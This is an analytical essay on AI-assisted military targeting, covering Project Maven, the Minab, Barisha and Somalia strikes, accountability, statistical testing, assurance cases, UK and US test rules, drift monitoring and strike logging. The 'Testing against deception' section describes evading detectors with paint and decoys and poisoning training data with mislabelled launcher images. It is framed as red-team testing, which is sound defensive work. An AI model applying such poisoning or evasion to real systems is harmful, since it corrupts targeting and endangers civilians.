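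AI makes it easier for everyone to blame someone else, which Blanchard and Bruun describe as the problem of "many hands". In Minab, the people involved range from those who maintained the database to the officer who approved the target. Each may have made a small mistake or none, and a court that looks for one guilty person may not find one.

Crootof agrees that people should not face criminal charges if nobody acted wilfully, but objects that this leaves victims of accidents with no remedy. Crootof therefore proposes a scheme that compensates civilians without requiring them to prove a crime. This would also give the armed forces a financial reason to prevent mistakes, although $10 million a year would be a tiny share of the Pentagon's budget.

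### Whether decision support needs binding limits

Supporters of new rules can point out that current law mostly takes effect after people have been killed, and then depends on evidence that the attacker controls. The terms "feasible" and "appropriate" are flexible enough that a force could review 1,000 targets in a day and claim to have complied. A specific rule is easier to check. The bill before the House of Representatives would require a non-AI source for every AI-generated target. It has weaknesses, but an inspector could at least establish whether a commander had followed it.

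Opponents reply that the legal duties that govern attacks already apply to every strike, however the target was found. Rules about AI also need to define it. A broad definition could cover route planners and spreadsheets, and developers could design around a narrow one. Limits could also hold back software that protects civilians, such as a program that searches target lists for schools. A treaty binds only the states that join it. Crootof, a severe critic of the Pentagon, thinks it already has the tools to use AI responsibly but lacks the commitment to use them.

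Minab gives each side some support. If the strike happened as most accounts describe, the law already prohibited the failure to verify the target, so a new prohibition would have added little. But the general duty to verify did not ensure that anyone carried out the check. American doctrine left target vetting optional, and the administration was free to cut the staff whose job was to look for civilians.

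This suggests that the most useful binding rules would be about procedure, and that they could start in domestic law. Congress could make vetting compulsory for planned targets, require a current source independent of the original entry, and order commands to keep a record of what the approving officer saw. It would have to make an exception for defence against incoming missiles, but could write the rules without defining AI.

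## Testing and assurance before and during use

Requiring someone to vet every target helps only if the software and the people checking it perform as expected, and armed forces have to establish that by testing. This is harder than testing most civilian products. A carmaker can collect millions of pictures of pedestrians, while an army may have only a few dozen of a new enemy launcher. The enemy changes its disguises once it notices which ones fail. Developers may replace the model every few weeks, and secrecy keeps out most of the outside researchers who find faults in civilian software. Testing the software alone also leaves out the person who approves each strike.

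Often nobody learns the right answer, even afterwards. In early 2020, US Africa Command maintained that more than a decade of air strikes and raids in Somalia had caused two civilian casualties (The Intercept, 2020). Its own documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, alleging that at least 18 civilians had been killed or wounded. A tester who accepted the official count as true would score almost every strike as correct. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, so outsiders now have even less information.

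### How many clean trials are enough

If a system completes n independent, representative trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A system that fails with probability p in each trial has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of completing all n without a failure. Testers usually treat a failure rate as implausible if it would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

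To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total, with no further failures. A system that meets the requirement can still fail the test. With a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the allowed rate, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

The trials also have to include enough launchers, filmed on many separate occasions. To show that a detector misses fewer than 1 launcher in 1,000, testers need 3,000 launchers, and if 1 percent of vehicles are launchers, they would have to film 300,000 vehicles to get them. If all 3,000 pictures of launchers come from 30 flights, and those from the same flight share the same light, ground and camera, the evidence may be closer to 30 trials than to 3,000. The upper bound on the miss rate would then be about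 10 percent.

An average can also conceal conditions in which the detector often fails. Five kinds of weather, four of terrain, three viewing angles and four disguises make 240 combinations, so 3,000 trials allow about 12 of each. Twelve trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. An enemy who discovers that the detector fails on netted vehicles in wet woodland will move its launchers there, and the average over all 240 combinations will no longer predict how well the detector performs in the war.

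Adding the analyst slows every trial. At five minutes each, 3,000 trials take 250 hours of skilled work. Testers would learn little from most of those hours about how well the analyst catches errors, because most of the software's recommendations would be right. They therefore have to plant wrong ones. Even 100 planted errors give only a rough estimate. If analysts catch 80 of them, their true catch rate probably lies between 71 and 87 percent.

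### Updates and new theatres

The 3/n bound applies only to the version testers examined. Retraining a model to recognise tanks in snow can make it worse at recognising them in sand, an effect engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Strictly speaking, testers must restart the count of failure-free trials after every update, and few armies could run 3,000 new trials every fortnight.

Developers should rerun the old test pictures, which takes minutes. But if they use the same pictures to judge every update, they will tend to keep changes that happen to suit those pictures, and the score will rise faster than real performance. They can also run the old and new versions on, say, 100,000 unlabelled pictures from the field. If the versions disagree on 400, analysts can examine those 400 and find most of what the update changed, but not the errors that both versions make.

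A new theatre also weakens the old result because the images change, as Maven's developers found in the Philippines and Ukraine. The base rate usually changes too. The old trials still count as evidence if the new place is similar. Engineers have to judge that similarity, but they can check it with little effort by running a few hundred local trials. If 300 trials produce no failures, the local failure rate is probably below 1 percent.

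### A short assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The invented example below is about software that flags missile launchers in satellite pictures and leaves approval to an analyst.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Of the flags that analysts approve, fewer than 1 in 100 are wrong |
| Conditions of use | One version of the model; daylight pictures of open country in one named region; at least five minutes and a second picture from the same day for each flag |
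| Evidence on the model | On pictures from that region which the developers had never seen, 900 of 1,000 flags were right |
| Evidence on analysts and model together | Serving analysts approved 95 percent of the right flags and 15 of 300 wrong flags that testers had planted |
| Remaining doubts | New decoys; tired or complacent analysts; launchers the model never flags |

For every 1,000 flags, the analysts would approve 855 of the 900 right ones and 5 of the 100 wrong ones, so 0.6 percent of their 860 approvals would be wrong. Because the trial was small, the analysts' true rate of approving wrong flags could plausibly be as high as about 8 percent. In that case, 0.9 percent of approvals would be wrong, which still satisfies the claim. If the testers had planted only 100 wrong flags and the analysts had approved 5, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 10 percent. Up to 1.2 percent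 of approvals could then be wrong, and the evidence would not support the claim.

The conditions of use matter just as much. If the army moved the software to a region where only half the flags were right, the same analysts would approve 475 of 500 right flags and 25 of 500 wrong ones. One approval in 20 would be wrong, five times the rate the claim allows, although neither the software nor the analysts had got worse.

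A sceptical reviewer would probably start with the planted errors. If the testers planted lorries and cranes while the enemy builds convincing decoys, the analysts' 95 percent catch rate is weak evidence of how well they would catch errors in the war. The reviewer should also ask for separate claims about missed launchers and about civilians near the target, because this claim covers only whether the flagged object is a launcher.

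A known weakness of assurance cases is that the team writing one usually wants approval. The team can supply evidence for every item and never look for reasons to withhold approval. The case is more convincing if someone outside the team has had time, data and a clear instruction to find flaws in it.

### Britain's JSP 936

The main British rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. They explicitly cover decision support, including software that develops courses of action. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) presents JSP 936 as the more detailed directive under five ethical principles from 2022.

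Teams must define where the AI is meant to work and limit its use, whether by place, time or function, so that the risks are easier to measure. They must also keep separate data for training, for their own tests and for checks by an independent team. After an update, they must test old behaviour as well as new. The riskiest projects need approval from the second permanent secretary, who is one of the ministry's most senior officials, or in exceptional cases from a minister. If nobody can assure a system to an acceptable level of risk, the ministry must not adopt it.

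JSP 936 requires confidence "commensurate with the risk associated with failure" but gives no maximum failure rate. That flexibility makes sense for rules that cover both personnel software and missiles, but it means two teams could reasonably hold similar targeting aids to quite different standards. Someone has to turn the requirement into a number before anyone can work out how many trials are enough.

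A team may also argue that its AI is no riskier than the people or equipment it replaces. This comparison is fair if the team has measured how well those people did, which Project Maven long failed to do. The number of targets also matters, because an aid with the same error rate as the old staff makes ten times as many errors if it handles ten times as many targets.

The directive separates what teams "must" do from what they "should" do. Identifying sources of information other than the AI's advice is only a "should", as is having an expert check output that supports important or risky decisions. These provisions come closest to independent evidence, and they ought to be compulsory for critical decisions. The ministry also admits in its cover note that the document describes an ideal end state in many respects, since many of the supporting tools are still in development.

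### American testing rules

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational testing, in which ordinary users try a system under realistic conditions. It covers AI-enabled systems as well as autonomous ones, and defines AI-enabled systems to include any software that uses AI. It can therefore apply to decision support that falls outside the directive on autonomous weapons.

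Under the manual, testers keep a set of data that the developers never see. It must include typical examples, unfamiliar ones and erroneous inputs, and it should grow over time. Testers must also evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it behaves unexpectedly. These tests are a much better basis for judging a targeting aid than accuracy alone.

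The biggest gap in the manual, as issued in December 2024, is that it excludes generative AI. It could therefore apply to a vision model that marks a launcher, but not to the language model that summarises the evidence and recommends a strike. The Pentagon intended to add generative AI once test procedures had matured. The exclusion was understandable, because testers can count wrong labels more easily than misleading paragraphs, but it is harder to defend now that officers use language models inside Maven.

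The Department of Defense's guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends testing whether users trust a system as much as its performance deserves. A second guidebook from the department (2025) recommends assurance-case arguments and runtime assurance for autonomous systems. Runtime assurance usually means a simple separate program that monitors the AI in use and intervenes when the AI goes outside set limits. For a targeting aid, such a program could block any recommendation that relies on a picture more than a day old.

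### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Enforcing these rules takes staff. The armed services run most operational tests, under the supervision of a central office. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered that office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons.

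The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress, add up to 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 the following month and 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Civilian posts have therefore fallen by about half and the number of programmes by about a third, though staff cuts were only one of several reasons for the shorter list.

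GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, which partly supports Hegseth's argument. But it also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The lack of expertise is a particular problem for AI, because a supervisor has to know enough to ask whether the test images resemble those the system will process in war.

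The office also lost outside help. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reports that the Pentagon ended all the work the Institute for Defense Analyses did for it. The institute managed a repository of test data, and GAO asked whether the Pentagon should build its own. A shared repository would especially help with AI testing, because testers could compare a new version of a system with every earlier one.

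None of this stops a service from testing its software well, but it does mean that fewer people outside the programme will notice if it tests badly. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) argues that making military AI safe and effective can't be the job of any one part of the system. That is true, but somebody still has to check that at least one of the offices sharing the job has done it.

### Testing against deception

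The 3/n rule assumes that the trials resemble the conditions the system will meet in use. An enemy can deliberately break that assumption. If one paint pattern in a thousand hides a launcher from the detector, the failure rate measured in random tests will be about 1 in 1,000. If the enemy finds that pattern and paints it on every launcher, the failure rate in use will be close to 100 percent.

Testers therefore need a red team, a group that plays the enemy and tries to make the system fail. The Pentagon's manual requires tests against several kinds of attack. In evasion, the enemy alters what the sensor detects, for example with paint, nets or a decoy. In data poisoning, the enemy corrupts the data used to train the model. It might release thousands of pictures of launchers with a white stripe, labelled "crane". A model trained on them could perform well in every ordinary test and still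 miss any launcher with a white stripe.

An enemy that captures a copy of the software can test its decoys against the model and adjust them until the model classifies them as real. A red team should sometimes have the same access. It can then report how many attempts and how much money it needed to defeat the model, which is more useful to a commander than a failure rate that the enemy can change.

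The red team should try to deceive the analyst as well. It could surround a decoy with fresh tyre tracks and fake radio traffic, so that the second source seems to confirm the first. Or it could put out enough cheap decoys to double the number of flags, which would cut the time for each from ten minutes to five. The analysts might then approve more mistakes even though the software performs as before, and a test at a comfortable pace would not reveal this.

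### Limits, monitoring and withdrawal

The simplest protection after testing is to stop people from using a tool under untested conditions. Software can switch off its recommendations outside an approved region, or when an image comes from an unfamiliar sensor or angle. Approval can also expire after three months or at the next update. Commanders in trouble will sometimes want to go beyond these limits, and may be right to. It is probably better to let a named senior officer override the limits, with a warning on the analyst's screen, than to impose a ban that troops learn to bypass.

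Conditions can also change inside the approved region. Engineers call the resulting change in the data or in performance "drift", and both the British and American rules require armed forces to watch for it. Suppose analysts rejected 10 percent of flags during testing. If they later reject 40 out of 200 in one week, something has almost certainly changed, because chance alone would produce a rate that high less than once in 10,000 weeks. If they reject 4 out of 20, the rate is the same, but chance alone would produce a rate that high 13 percent of the time. A headquarters that handles many flags can therefore detect drift within days, while one that handles few may need months.

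A steady rejection rate offers limited reassurance, because the model may be getting worse while the analysts trust it more and check less. Airport security services deal with a similar problem by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. A targeting cell could similarly insert flags it knows are wrong, provided the software removes them before anyone can order a strike.

Missed targets are harder to monitor. In the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, the detector misses 5 launchers and leaves 9,707 vehicles unflagged. If analysts check 500 of those at random, they have less than a one-in-four chance of finding any of the 5. It makes more sense for the army to park a few of its own or captured launchers in the area and count how many the detector finds.

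Monitoring is only useful if somebody acts on it. JSP 936 requires teams to halt a system safely when it is doing severe harm or poses catastrophic risks. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. The American manual calls for monitoring that supports returning a system to an earlier version or switching it to a safer mode. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, objects that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm.

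An automatic pause also has risks, because an enemy could try to trigger one by inventing casualties, and troops could lose a tool in the middle of a battle. A narrower rule would avoid much of this. After a strike like the one in Minab, a command could stop using AI recommendations for buildings, but keep using them for ships and missile launchers, until someone had found out whether the software contributed. Before the war, the command should decide what would trigger a pause, because people will be reluctant to do so when the tool seems most useful.

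### Logs and the strikes Central Command could not trace

Investigators can only tell whether software contributed to a mistake if they have a record of what it recommended and what the person did. In February 2024 the United States struck targets in Iraq and Syria after militias killed three American soldiers in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, confirmed that AI had helped find targets, according to BNN Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*. Moore's account covered 85 strikes.

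A strike in Iraq that month also killed a student named Abdul-Rahman. When journalists asked about it, Central Command first said that nothing indicated AI was used at any point in targeting. It then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes, Airwars reports. The command added that it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or the estimate of civilian harm, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*.

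The command may have had records it did not search or did not want to discuss. But if the second answer was accurate, the command's investigators could not have established whether AI had contributed, so the first answer had no basis. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and says none so far has examined the technology used in choosing the target. The Pentagon could therefore investigate every reported death without learning anything about its software.

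Tracing AI through a strike is harder than it sounds. A model may mark a building in January, an analyst may add it to a database in March, and a planner may take it from there a year later without knowing that software found it. A useful log therefore has to follow the target from the first detection to the strike. At each step it should record:

- the version of the model and the pictures or documents it used
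- the recommendation, score and explanation on the screen
- what other evidence the person opened, and for how long
- what the person decided and why
- what investigators later found at the site

With such records, a command could count approvals that took less than 20 seconds and check how often analysts were right when they overruled the software. Testers could also use the field results to correct the assurance case. After Minab, Klare could report only that AI's role was unclear. A complete log would probably have settled much of that question within days.

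Logs are an imperfect record of how carefully officers review information. A file may stay open for five minutes because an officer is studying it or because they have left the desk. Officers who expect blame may open extra documents just to look thorough. The logs would also be valuable to an enemy, so most would remain secret. An inspector with clearance could still read them, but it is unclear whether such logs are currently kept.

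### The Barisha strike of 2019

Outsiders know something about AI's role in only a few strikes, including one in the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was riding home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. Shabibi writes in *Maven's dawn* (2026) that Maven's AI detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Barakat lost his right arm and partial use of his left hand. His friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died.

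The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only this year, in Katrina Manson's history of the project. It is not clear from Shabibi's account what the commander saw on the screen or why the vehicle seemed to be a threat.

The model was supposed to find vehicles and it found one that people had overlooked, so a test of its accuracy would have counted the result as correct. If the men were farm workers on their way home, the mistake was about who was in the vehicle and what they intended, which the detection could not show.

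The case also complicates the idea that better detection makes war safer for civilians. If nobody had noticed the vehicle, nobody would have attacked it. A detector that finds more vehicles gives commanders more chances to hit the wrong one as well as the right one, unless they get better at identifying the people inside at the same rate.

### What happened in Somalia after Maven arrived

Shabibi's investigation, a joint project of Airwars and The Intercept, also looks for a pattern across many strikes. Maven's vision models reached an air base in Somalia in December 2017. The investigation compares Airwars' records of alleged American strikes from the two years before that date with those from the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

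| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Minimum civilian deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came with the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore reflect more strikes, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike.

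The rise from 1 in 7 (roughly 9 harmful strikes out of 64) to 1 in 5 (roughly 32 out of 153) is weak evidence by itself. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in four. Airwars' figures are also minimum counts based largely on reports from a country where journalists and investigators can reach few of the sites.

Maven was one of several changes. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which lifted stricter Obama-era rules. Those rules had required commanders to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The looser rules applied for the last nine months of the "before" period,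 so the comparison does not cleanly separate their effect from Maven's.

Crews did not necessarily rely on Maven once it arrived. The first models sent to Somalia performed so badly that analysts soon stopped using them for a while. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so some of the 153 may have had nothing to do with it. Shabibi acknowledges these problems and concludes that establishing AI's role across enough cases is close to impossible. The Intercept published the analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The title is accurate about the timing, but readers could easily take it as a claim about the cause.

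The analysis is still useful for challenging claims that AI has already made strikes safer. Palantir told the journalists that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Software could plausibly protect civilians, but Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm in Somalia. Palantir can't credit Maven with saving lives there, because of the same gaps in the evidence that prevent anyone from blaming it for the additional deaths.

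The early deployment was a kind of field test. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars, and Manson writes that mistakes there carried less operational risk. That may have been true for the US military, but it was not true for people living near the targets. The test produced no public measurement of what happened to them.

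A better study would compare strikes with and without AI under the same rules, in the same area and against the same kinds of target. To reliably detect a rise in the share of harmful strikes from 14 to 20 percent, researchers would need about 600 strikes with AI and 600 without. There were too few strikes in Somalia for this. The campaign against Iran had far more than enough, but Maven supported almost all of them, leaving hardly any for comparison. For its next deployment, the Pentagon could give new functions to some randomly chosen targeting cells a few months before others and log what each cell does.
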